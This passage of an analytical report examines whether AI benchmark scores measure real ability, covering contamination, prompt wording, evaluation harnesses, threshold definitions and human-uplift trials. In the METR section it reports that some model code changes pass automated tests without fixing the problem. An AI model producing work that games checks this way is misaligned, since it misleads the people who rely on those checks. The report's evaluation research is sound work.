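| MBPP, reworded | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3%, 67.0% |

On MuSR, the model gained up to 22 points on mysteries it had not trained on, about as much as it gained on those it had trained on. It can't have done this by memorising answers. It may have learned how the generator constructs its cases, for example by giving suspects a means, a motive and an opportunity. It probably also imitated its teacher's reasoning. In a separate run with exact copies, the trained model reached 87.1% with solutions from Claude Opus 4.5, which scores 91.6%, but only 82.5% with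 solutions from the weaker GPT-4.1 mini.

This result shows that tests such as GSM1k can miss gains from this kind of training. A matched fresh test would have resembled the untrained half of MuSR, so it would have shown almost no drop, even though training had raised both scores by more than 20 points.

The team calls such gains shallow generalisation, because they extend to new items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. The evidence that they don't extend to related benchmarks is weak. MuSR's control, a set of detective puzzles called TrueDetective, was so hard that Olmo 3 scored 28%, compared with about 24% for random guessing. A real improvement in reasoning might not have raised that score. ZebraLogic's control, ARC-Challenge (unrelated to ARC-AGI), consists of science questions, so better logic might not have helped much there either. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge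 both problems.

MBPP had the most suitable control, HumanEval. Both ask for short Python functions, and the model already scored 55.3% on HumanEval. Training on reworded MBPP exercises raised that score by almost 12 points. The gain is only just outside the margin of error, but it suggests that the model had become better at writing short functions in general. Training on exact copies didn't have this effect. The reworded solutions had a comment above each line of code, which may have helped the model learn more from them.

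The team also trained Olmo 3 on texts that resembled test items but weren't equivalent to them, and scores didn't improve substantially. This comparison shows little about MuSR, because the training data had nothing much like a MuSR mystery.

The team also tested what it considered a realistic amount of exposure. It trained three models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then repeated the training with 500 of these replaced by reworded MuSR mysteries, four for each of 125 test items. After ten passes through the data, the contaminated models scored 10 to 11 points higher than the clean ones on the other half of MuSR. For Olmo 3, though, 6.4 of the 11.4 points came from a drop in the clean model's score between the fifth and tenth passes.

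The rate of four duplicates per 10,000 examples was the team's estimate for MBPP. That rate is plausible for simple programming exercises, which many people write and publish, but the search had found no duplicates of MuSR mysteries. The experiment therefore shows how this much exposure could affect a score, but provides little evidence of how much exposure has actually raised MuSR scores.

### Practice on ARC puzzles

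ARC-AGI's organisers keep some puzzles private, which makes it unlikely that a model has seen those exact puzzles but doesn't prevent it from being trained on others in the same format. They saw a sign of such training when they tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. They gave the model each puzzle as rows of numbers, with instructions that didn't mention ARC or colours. Yet its reasoning included "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid", which matches the colours ARC uses for those numbers.

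Chollet and colleagues conclude that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material. They admit they can't measure how much this helps models, or tell whether the exposure was deliberate. The colour code alone is weak evidence of a large effect, because a model could have learned it from web pages about ARC without practising the puzzles.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes how practice could have a larger effect. A developer asks a model to invent puzzles and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, and trains the model on the reasoning behind the correct ones. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles, enough to cover most of the kinds the private set is likely to contain. The model would then less often need to work out an unfamiliar rule during the test, which is the ability ARC was supposed to measure.

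Training on many similar examples doesn't always help. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) reports an attempt to train an open model to give the answer grid without reasoning, using 37,201 ARC-style examples, most of them synthetic. The trained model scored about 2% on ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set, close to the original model's 1.5% with reasoning turned off. The researchers concluded that the training examples had to include the reasoning as well as the answer.

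Higher scores on public questions than on private ones would be another sign of exposure. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) cites the company Poetiq as saying that many models do significantly worse on ARC's semi-private puzzles than on the public ones. The article gives no figures, and the sets may differ in difficulty. Even equal scores wouldn't rule out practice with the puzzle format, which would help on both sets.

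*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) examined the rules that models gave for their answers to ConceptARC, a set of 480 test grids based on 16 simple concepts. When OpenAI's o3 produced a correct grid from a text version of the puzzle, its stated rule fitted the demonstrations but missed the intended idea 21% of the time, compared with about 4% for people. The models repeatedly used the same devices, such as drawing a box around a group of cells, whatever the concept. Practice on similar puzzles could explain this, but the study doesn't identify the cause.

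### What exposure cannot explain

Copying cannot explain how a model solves a problem that nobody has solved before. OpenAI reports such results on the cycle double cover conjecture and on gaps between prime numbers. Chollet and colleagues cite a new result in quantum physics, which the physicist Steve Hsu obtained with an AI system that proposes and checks answers. Someone may have published an equivalent result in a forgotten paper, but experts can search for it.

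If such results hold up, they refute the claim that language models can only repeat what they have read, but they don't show that any particular benchmark score is accurate. A new proof shows that a model can succeed at least once, perhaps after many failed attempts, while a benchmark score is meant to measure how often it succeeds. A model that can prove a new theorem could still get 15 of its 85 points on a school maths test from leaked questions.

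A model that solves unsolved problems may still have had extensive practice in the field. Chollet and colleagues argue that reasoning systems work reliably where their training covers the field and software can check the answers, whereas human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in this way. This contrast seems overstated, since mathematicians also study for years before they prove anything new. The more important difference may be how much practice each needs, which a benchmark score does not measure.

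Whether training on similar tasks undermines a claim about a model depends on the claim. An employer who wants short Python functions needn't care that a model learned to write them from thousands of similar exercises. A high score on new exercises of this kind is enough to support the claim that the model can write such functions. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that shallow generalisation could be useful in this way if developers managed to include all common tasks in training.

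The claim that a model is good at reasoning in general needs more support than a score on one benchmark. One recommendation is to report each score alongside the score on a control benchmark from the same field, on which the model already does well above chance. If the first score rises and the control score does not, the improvement may be limited to the first test.

Claims about AGI in Chollet's sense are the most vulnerable, because he defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns something new. Testing this requires tasks that the developer could not have prepared the model for. *ARC-AGI-3* says that future private sets will have to differ in kind from the public examples. The benchmark's designers also tried to make each game different from existing video games and from the other games in the set.

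As a practical check, they judged two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. This standard is lenient. If two games need programs of equal length that share 80% of their code, the combined program is only 40% shorter, so the pair passes. A model that had practised on one game could still have a considerable advantage on the other.

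## How much does a score depend on how the test is given?

Two people can test a model on the same unseen questions and get different scores if one formats the questions differently, allows more attempts, or lets the model keep more of its earlier work. Anyone who interprets a score crossing a threshold as a change in the model needs to know how large these effects are.

### Wording and layout

With early language models, the layout of a prompt alone could decide the score. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied features that carry no meaning, such as capital letters, spaces and separators. The accuracy of Llama-2-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters, differed by up to 76 percentage points between layouts. That is the most extreme case, but layout still affected accuracy in larger models and when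 prompts included more solved examples. A layout that suited one model often didn't suit another, so giving every model the same layout does not make a comparison fair.

Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, found that rankings also changed. Changing the order of the options, or the way the tester picks out the model's answer, shifted models by up to eight places on tests such as MMLU. When many models score about the same, a small change in score can move a model several places.

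Gemini Ultra's result on MMLU shows how the method of questioning can affect a threshold. Google's technical report gave two scores for the model, and two for GPT-4:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples, then a direct answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 attempts with written reasoning, then a vote | 90.0% | 87.3% |

In the second method, the model answers each question 32 times, reasoning before each answer. If enough of the answers agree, the most common one counts. Otherwise, the model answers without reasoning.

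Voting helps when a model is right more often than not. If it gets a question right in 60% of independent attempts, the majority of 31 attempts will be right about 87% of the time. At 40%, the majority will be right only about 13% of the time, which is presumably why Google's method ignores a weak vote.

Google's claim that Gemini Ultra outperformed human experts, whose score was estimated at 89.8%, depended on the second method. With the usual method, the model scored six points below the experts and also below GPT-4. Neither score is wrong. Letting the model reason before it answers seems fair, since people do that in exams too, but they don't take the exam 32 times and submit their most common answers.

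### Are newer models less sensitive?

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions of six multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, in ways that should not change the right answer. The table gives each model's drop, in percentage points, from the original questions to the most harmful change of each type, averaged over the six tests:

| Model | Typos, spacing and missing small words | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrases |
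|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These figures probably overstate the problem for a careful tester. Each is for the worst of several changes, and the lowest of several noisy scores tends to fall below the original score even if none of the changes matters. The largest drops for the two commercial models also came from damaged text, which testers rarely type, though users often do.

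A single change in how the test was given altered the ranking of six openly available models in 63% of cases. The effect may be smaller than this suggests, because one swap between two nearly equal models counts as an altered ranking.

Romanou and colleagues also measure what share of a model's varying results comes from the wording. Let q be the share of a question's versions that the model gets right, and s its average score over all questions and versions. The total variance then splits into two parts:

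s(1 − s) = variance of q between questions + average of q(1 − q)

The brittleness score is the last term, the part due to wording, divided by the total. The score was roughly half for most of the open models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. Each version was run only once, so some of the score reflects ordinary randomness.

A high brittleness score doesn't mean that the benchmark score is unstable. Imagine two models that both waver on 10% of the questions, getting them right in half the versions:

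| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it always gets right | 90% | 50% |
| Questions it gets right half the time | 10% | 10% |
| Questions it never gets right | 0% | 40% |
| Average score | 95% | 55% |
| Brittleness score | 53% | 10% |

On a 1,000-question test, either model's score would vary by only about one point in each direction between versions, if its answers to different questions change independently. Model A is much more "brittle" only because it has few other failures. Romanou and colleagues similarly attribute the high brittleness they found on MMLU to saturation.

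Another study, *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), found that the prompt hardly affected leading models' scores. It tested models on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test with no extra instructions, with an expert persona, and with a fixed answer format. The leading models scored between 97% and 99% throughout, and the results for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 ruled out a difference of two points or more between prompts.

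GPT-5 did worse in *Brittlebench* when given a persona or other added context. A likely reason is that Romanou and colleagues kept its reasoning to a minimum and asked only for the answer letter. But reasoning may not help much with typos, extra spaces and missing words. When they let Claude Opus 4.5 reason before answering, its average drop from such changes shrank only from 2.8 points to 2.4.

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that models become consistent on a task as they master it, which fits the LSAT result. They gave nine openly available models 100 questions from each of six datasets, each in 24 versions that differed in wording, solved examples, randomness settings and stray characters. A model counted as consistent on a question only if all 24 answers agreed. Models' scores explained 92.4% of the variance in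 their consistency.

Accuracy and consistency are linked partly by definition. Two different answers to a multiple-choice question can't both be right, so a model that is always right is always consistent. A weak model could still be consistently wrong, so the finding that this is uncommon is more informative. Consistency also depended on more than ability. On a set of yes-or-no questions, two OpenAI models scored within a point of each other, but the larger was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%.

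Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that a high score on a task shows that a model is ready to be used for it. On their easiest dataset, where the task is to judge whether film reviews are positive, models scored 95–97% but still changed their answer at least once on 6–19% of the reviews. These changes could matter to someone who relies on individual answers, but they matter less for a threshold because changes in opposite directions largely cancel out in the total.

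The prompt's wording therefore probably changes a score near the ceiling by no more than a point or two when a strong model reasons before answering. Shifts of five points or more are still plausible when a model must answer immediately.

### What GPT-5.6 Sol could not remember

The tester has much more influence over the score on a long task, because the harness determines what information the model keeps from one step to the next. ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest example.

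In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model receives the game's grid as text and a short instruction to win, then replies with its next action. It has no tools. Like other reasoning models, it reasons in private text before it replies. According to OpenAI, the harness keeps the visible reply after each action but discards the private reasoning, so on its next turn the model can see its earlier moves and brief notes, but not the thinking behind them.

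The harness also uses rolling truncation, which deletes the oldest messages, and the moves in them, when the record exceeds 175,000 characters. A full grid has 4,096 cells, so the record can hold about 42 grids at most. In one public game, the sixth level alone takes people about 50 actions.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning from one turn to the next. Compaction replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary instead of deleting it. With both settings, the model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

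The model no longer had to work out the game from scratch on every turn, so it spent less time thinking before each action and followed a plan for longer. OpenAI did not publish a separate score for each setting, so how much each contributed is unknown.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Claude Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private games. In the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If the ratio were the same with the new settings that produced the 38.3%, its semi-private score would be about 22%, below Opus 5's.

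ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as materially easier than the semi-private ones, but the organization's later testing policy says they are harder. For GPT-5.6 Sol, at least, the results are consistent with the first description.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

For GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize ran the comparison itself on the semi-private games. Its second harness, the Provider Adapter, uses the developer's own features for managing memory, which for Astra meant retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize tested six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

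| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

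Astra's lowest score with the adapter is 34 points above its highest score without it. Changing the effort level moved its score by 45 points in the standard harness but only about 3 with the adapter. More effort per move also tended to make a run cheaper, perhaps because the model wasted fewer moves.

The standard-harness score of 35.2% with no reasoning is odd because it is twice the score at low effort. This may be because a model with no private reasoning thinks in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while at low effort it thinks privately and loses that thinking after every move. ARC Prize doesn't discuss the reversal, and it runs each condition only once, so some of the difference could be chance.

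When OpenAI launched Astra, many reports compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Those scores came from different harnesses, as The Next Web later pointed out, admitting that its own launch coverage had also mixed them. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. With the memory settings turned on, the closest available comparison is 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 99.9% for Astra, but these scores come from different sets of games.

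The best scores in the two harnesses also come from different levels of effort. OpenAI sent journalists a draft announcement that gave 98.6%, the adapter's result at maximum effort. The published version gave a figure close to the 99.9% at high effort. The difference hardly matters here, but reporting the best of several runs can matter a great deal when a score is close to a threshold.

Comparisons between developers have the same problem. ARC Prize had little time before Claude Opus 5's release, so it tested the model only at high effort. Opus 5's 30.2% is therefore better compared with Astra's 54.8% at high effort than with Astra's 62.7% at maximum effort.

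### A common interface or the developer's own settings

ARC Prize wants to test all models through a single minimal interface so that differences in score reflect differences between models. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that a future AGI should not need help designed for each new task, and that a harness can contain much of its designers' intelligence. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves.

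The foundation also asked researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on all 25. With a harness from researchers at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that such harnesses work on familiar games but don't make the model better at new ones.

It also concluded that the test's format was not what held models back. The later experiments count against this. Opus 4.6 overcame the format's limits in one game with a hand-made strategy, but GPT-5.6 Sol's score nearly tripled when OpenAI removed some of those limits.

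OpenAI argues that a test should run a model with the settings people use in practice. It trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning, and ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, preserve that reasoning. A harness that discards it tests the model under conditions few customers will encounter. OpenAI has a commercial interest here because it sells the interface it recommends, but the scores ARC Prize obtained with the adapter support its argument.

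The comparison with people also supports OpenAI's position here. ARC Prize says in its testing policy that it tries to give humans and AI systems the same procedure, so that neither has an advantage. Its human players had no notepad or code interpreter, but they could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. A model in the standard harness loses its earlier thoughts unless it writes them in its visible reply.

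ARC Prize could answer that knowing what to write down is part of intelligence. Astra, which kept compact notes on rules and coordinates, seems to have done this much better than earlier models. The standard harness therefore measures something useful, but its score combines skill at learning games with skill at writing notes for oneself.

The Decoder reports that Chollet, in a reply, accepted much of OpenAI's case. He considers general settings fair if the developer did not create them for the benchmark and every customer can use them. Harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format are still not allowed. He acknowledged that using different settings for different developers could make comparisons less equal, but found this acceptable if ARC Prize clearly reports the settings and the cost. The foundation now publishes both results.

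This seems a sensible compromise, because someone comparing developers under equal restrictions needs the standard score, while someone deciding whether to use Astra needs the score with the adapter. Even that score may not reflect everything a customer could do with the model. In a third setup, called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run code, and it built maze solvers and programs to predict patrols in the games. ARC Prize treats those results as the work of the model and its tools together.

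### What a low score leaves open

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the tester did not bring the ability out. Bringing it out is called elicitation, and the methods include better prompts, tools, more computing time and repeated attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on a test of learning unfamiliar games, in large part because it kept losing track of its earlier reasoning. From the score alone, an observer could reasonably have concluded that it was nearly incapable of learning such games.

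A genuine success is therefore stronger evidence than a failure. It shows that the model can do the task under at least one set of conditions, whereas a failure shows only that the model didn't do it under the conditions tried. In diagnostic test terms, weak elicitation produces misses, where the model has a capability that the test doesn't detect.

Too much help produces false signs of a transition instead. The harness that replays human moves needs no intelligent model to score well, and the Duke harness supplied a strategy that Opus 4.6 had not found by itself. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. Whether that reveals a hidden ability depends on how much knowledge of these particular games Nvidia's engineers had built into the harness.

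Testers can't try every setup, but they can check whether more effort still raises the score. In the standard harness, Astra gained 8 points between high and maximum effort, so a still higher setting might have raised its score further. With the adapter, its scores were close to 100% and barely changed with effort. A low score that stayed flat across several harnesses and budgets would be much better evidence of inability than a single failed run.

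### What counts as a crossing

A threshold of "85% on ARC-AGI-3" is too vague to settle whether Astra crossed it, since six of its twelve results are above 85% and six below. A usable version would have to state at least the following conditions, here with one possible choice for each:

| Condition | Possible choice |
|---|---|
| Model | A version that customers can buy, at its highest reasoning effort |
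| Tasks | The 55 semi-private games |
| Harness | Provider Adapter, without code execution or web search |
| Attempts | One run, which counts whatever the result |
| Budget | Five times the human number of actions per level, and $20,000 in total |

Under these rules, Astra crossed the threshold with 98.6% at a cost of $17,332. If the rules had required the standard harness, it would have missed the required score and exceeded the budget. ARC Prize's testing policy limits each run to $10,000, and all twelve of Astra's runs cost more, so under that limit it would have had no valid result in either harness.

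Budgets affected the first version of ARC-AGI too, where the o3 preview passed 85% only by exceeding the foundation's spending limit.

The exact version of the model can matter just as much. According to The Next Web, *Fortune* found that OpenAI changed five figures in its announcement of Astra after publishing it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ExploitBench test rose from 5.5% to 11.5% because the new figure came from a level of reasoning that OpenAI does not sell. Anyone who set a threshold at 10% would need a rule on whether such a result counts. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the model version, harness and run.

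Even conditions that testers fix in advance can become outdated. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that step-by-step reasoning began as a technique that outside researchers added to language models, and that OpenAI later built it into its o1 model. The foundation expects the best ideas from today's harnesses to be built into models too. Banning a technique from the harness will then no longer keep it out of the test, and a model may cross the threshold because its developer has built the technique into it.

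## Does a high score carry over to real work?

Even if a model crosses a threshold under conditions everyone accepts, its score measures performance on test tasks, while an employer wants to know whether the model can do a job. One way to find out is to show answers that passed a test to the people who would have to use them.

### Automated tests and human reviewers

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, examined this question in March 2026 with SWE-bench Verified, which uses automated tests to judge a model's code changes. In a real project, a maintainer (a programmer responsible for the code) also reads each proposed change and decides whether to merge it into the project.

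METR recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's 12 projects. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5). METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written a change, though they may sometimes have been able to tell from the style. All five models are now more than a year old.

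Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, and a project's standards change. METR therefore mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had really merged in the past, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR treats this as the best result anyone could expect from the review and adjusts the models' results accordingly:

adjusted acceptance = share of AI-written changes accepted / share of human-written changes accepted

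If maintainers accept a model's changes on 34% of the tasks, its adjusted acceptance is 0.34/0.68, or 50%. A change that fails the automated tests counts as rejected.

After adjusting for the maintainers' inconsistency, the acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Even with the adjustment, roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would have failed the review.

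The size of the gap is less certain than the standard error suggests, because METR left out the uncertainty in the 68% acceptance rate for human-written changes. That rate is based on only 47 changes, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points in either direction. METR's counts imply that the models passed the tests on about 56% of the tasks and that the maintainers accepted their work on about 21%. The gap would be large at either end of the margin, at about 18 points if the true acceptance rate for human-written changes were 55% and about 30 if it were 81%.

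The review also differed from normal practice. The maintainers could not run the project's usual automatic checks, which made their job harder. But METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which are a common reason to send a change back.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the automated tests. To check this, it reviewed 31 failed changes, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid solution to only one task. With so few tasks, the true share with a valid solution could be as high as 19%. In a later audit, OpenAI found tests in this benchmark that reject working programs.

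The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project, or passed the tests without fixing the problem. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* stresses that many rejections were for functional errors, not style. This matters because an editor can tidy clumsy code in minutes, but code that doesn't solve the problem may need to be rewritten from scratch.

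The reasons for failure changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more changes that passed without solving the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many tasks that had failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality.

Two models that clear the same score threshold can differ considerably in how much of their work people would accept. GPT-5 passed the automated tests with 61 changes and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 63, but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker. METR also converted the results into time horizons, the length of task (in skilled-human working time) that a model completes half the time. GPT-5's horizon was 39 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 50 when judged by the tests, but these fell to 2 and 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. These estimates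 are rough because the tasks don't vary enough in length to make them precise.

The gap between the share of changes that passed and the share that maintainers accepted was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Setting one higher threshold for every project therefore wouldn't work, because a correction that suits one would be badly wrong for another.

It is unclear whether the gap is growing. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, but with a standard error of 5.5, the difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard. When METR kept only the models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn, the adjusted acceptance rate rose faster than the automated score.

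METR says it has not found a fundamental limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and received no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after the first review. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. But it warns against taking a score of 60% to mean that a model can resolve 60% of real software problems. It suspects that the same caution applies to other tests that people interpret as measures of work, including GDPval-AA, a benchmark of professional tasks.

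### Tidy tasks and large projects

A benchmark task usually comes with everything the solver needs, but much ordinary work depends on knowledge nobody has written down, such as why a team abandoned an earlier design. Benchmark tasks can also be small. In METR's sample from SWE-bench Verified, the human solution changed about 17 lines on average.

METR researchers tested AI tools on such work in early 2025. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were large, with 1.1 million lines of code on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, each about two hours long, and the team decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Most of them used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.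 The result was the change in working time:

change = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Allowing AI increased the time developers took by 19%, even though the leading models of the time could solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified by themselves. The raw difference was 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be somewhat harder, and the 19% estimate corrects for this. Machine learning experts had predicted that AI would cut the time by 38%, and economics experts had predicted 39%. The developers had expected a cut of 24%, and after finishing they still believed that AI had saved them 20%.

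Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew their projects very well, and the projects were large and complex. The tools also made many mistakes and lacked unwritten context about the projects. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. The team calls this analysis speculative because 246 tasks are too few to separate so many causes.

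The models' weakness alone cannot explain the slowdown, because the developers were free to ignore the AI whenever they liked. Someone who knew exactly when it helped should have been no slower than without it, but the developers used it on tasks where it slowed them down and did not notice.

These results are now history. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, of whom ten had taken part in the first. Negative figures in this table mean that AI saved time:

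| Trial | Developers | Change in working time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the later results clearly differs from zero, and METR considers them unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, so some refused to take part. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put people off too. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

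This kind of selection can hide most of a benefit. Suppose that AI saves 5% of the time on seven tasks in ten and 60% on the other three, and that all ten take equally long without it. The true saving is 21.5%. If developers hold back the three tasks where AI helps most, the measured saving will be 5%.

The forum post *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tries to estimate what is missing from the data. Using assumptions that deliberately favour AI, its writer gets an overall speedup of 20%, compared with about 6% in the existing data, and warns that none of the figures is a best guess. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but its trial can't show by how much.

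### People between the model and the result

In most benchmarks, the model receives a complete question and a program marks its reply, but in real work someone has to decide what to ask and what to do with the answer. Medicine is the clearest example, because language models now score almost perfectly on licensing exams.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people to identify the conditions described in medical scenarios and choose what to do, such as calling a doctor or going to hospital. Doctors helped write the ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. The team randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any other source, such as an internet search.

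When the researchers tested the models directly, the models identified the conditions in 94.9% of cases, according to The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods*. But Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports that people who used the same models identified relevant conditions in about a third of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44%. The control group did about as well.

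Even if every correct diagnosis in the AI groups came from the chatbot, people using the chatbots missed about two-thirds of the diagnoses that the models got right from the written scenarios. A written scenario gives the model all the relevant facts at once, whereas a worried person may leave out a crucial symptom or may not know which of several suggestions to believe.

The models were partly at fault because, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), they tended to give inaccurate and inconsistent information. Doctors also have to draw out facts that patients don't think to mention, and an exam that supplies all the facts can't measure that skill. The trial shows that the three models had the medical knowledge but could not reliably convey it to untrained people. All three date from 2024, and newer models may be better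 at asking questions.

Leading models had been outscoring experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, but laboratory work also requires manual skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they attempted five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half of them, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off.

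The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which 4 of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without (6.6%) did. The team had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so the result does not show that AI was useless. The outcome is also demanding because, as in other long chains of steps, failing any one task means failing overall.

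The AI group did slightly better on the finer measures. Growing cells had the highest success rate of the core tasks, and 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at it, compared with 55.3% of the others, though this difference could be chance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked. In a post hoc analysis that pooled all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A small benefit therefore seems more likely than none, and a very large one seems unlikely.

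The conversation logs suggest that both the models and the participants were at fault. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their work. Participants who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful source. Handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it than by reading instructions.

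Another difference is that experts write benchmark questions, in technical language, while the trial's participants were novices. An expert can often spot a wrong answer that a beginner may follow for a week. Hong and colleagues suggest that this explains why trained researchers have reported more success with AI than the novices in the trial had. The trial used models from mid-2025, and GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks, so the results don't show what a novice could do with the models of late 2026.

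### When writing is no longer the slow part

Trials last for weeks, but people and companies may need months to adjust to a new tool. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set the goal of doubling output within a year with the help of AI. The measure was the number of merged pull requests per engineer each month. (A pull request is a change to the code that a developer submits for review.)

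The company reached its target in the tenth month. In April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2. Part of that rise may have had other causes, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI with that of other developers at the company in the same months. They estimated that AI multiplied output by about 1.46. Output rose by around 12% as soon as developers adopted AI, and the rest of the gain came as they used it more.

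The size of this effect is uncertain because the developers chose when and how much to use AI. With two stricter statistical methods, the average gain after adoption is only about 14% and 18%, and neither result is clearly different from zero. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a benefit that grows over time. They also point out that the company had many new projects and no limits on AI spending, so its results are probably close to the best others could expect.

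The gain was about 44% in code projects begun since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain might be due to chance. This fits the 2025 trial, in which developers on mature projects gained nothing. It is also a reason to distrust any single estimate of how much AI helps programmers.

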